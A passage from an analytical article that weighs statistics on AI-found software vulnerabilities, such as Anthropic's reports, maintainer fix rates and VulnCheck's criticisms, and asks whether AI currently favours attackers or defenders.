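Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of everything the AI had found. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity uses a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen points out that 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, whereas 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The higher figure is the fairer measure, but it still leaves most of the reported flaws unfixed.

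Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the checked flaws were valid. Only a sixth of the total had been checked, and the rate counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw in curl. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that were made public, curl's developers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Projects less closely examined than curl may have received more useful reports.

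In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic accepts that human checking is the bottleneck. It has started sending unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which shifts the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. Cornelißen and VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, both have an interest in the comparison, but both sets of figures suggest that checking and fixing flaws now limit progress more than finding them does.

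### Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

One argument that AI favours defenders is that it has become good at finding flaws before attackers do. Anthropic reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, a benchmark for this skill, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Defenders can also search their own code before releasing it, while outsiders often have to wait for the release.

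So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI has found for defenders. In July, a VulnCheck researcher put the exploited share at 1% and concluded that AI was helping research more than attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). In November, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

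This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers ignore most flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by early November, and Google knew of only 141 exploited by the end of August, so 1% is not unusually low. The 1% figure also leaves out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on what happens after someone finds a flaw. An attacker can use the flaw at once, but a defender is safer only after someone has written a fix and the defender has installed it. Publishing a fix even helps attackers, because a system like the one Google found in November can work out the flaw from the fix. Each fix therefore starts a race between defenders installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw. Monthly disclosures rose from about 5,000 in January to 10,740 in August, which gives every organisation more updates to sort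 through.

Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck treats this as a sign of failure, since other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But if other researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers with similar tools probably can too, which would make the unfixed ones a real danger.

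On present evidence, AI favours whichever side can act sooner on a newly discovered flaw. A browser maker that writes its own fixes and sends them to users automatically may benefit overall. A water company has to wait for its supplier to write the fix and for a planned shutdown to install it, so the same discoveries are likely to leave it worse off for now.
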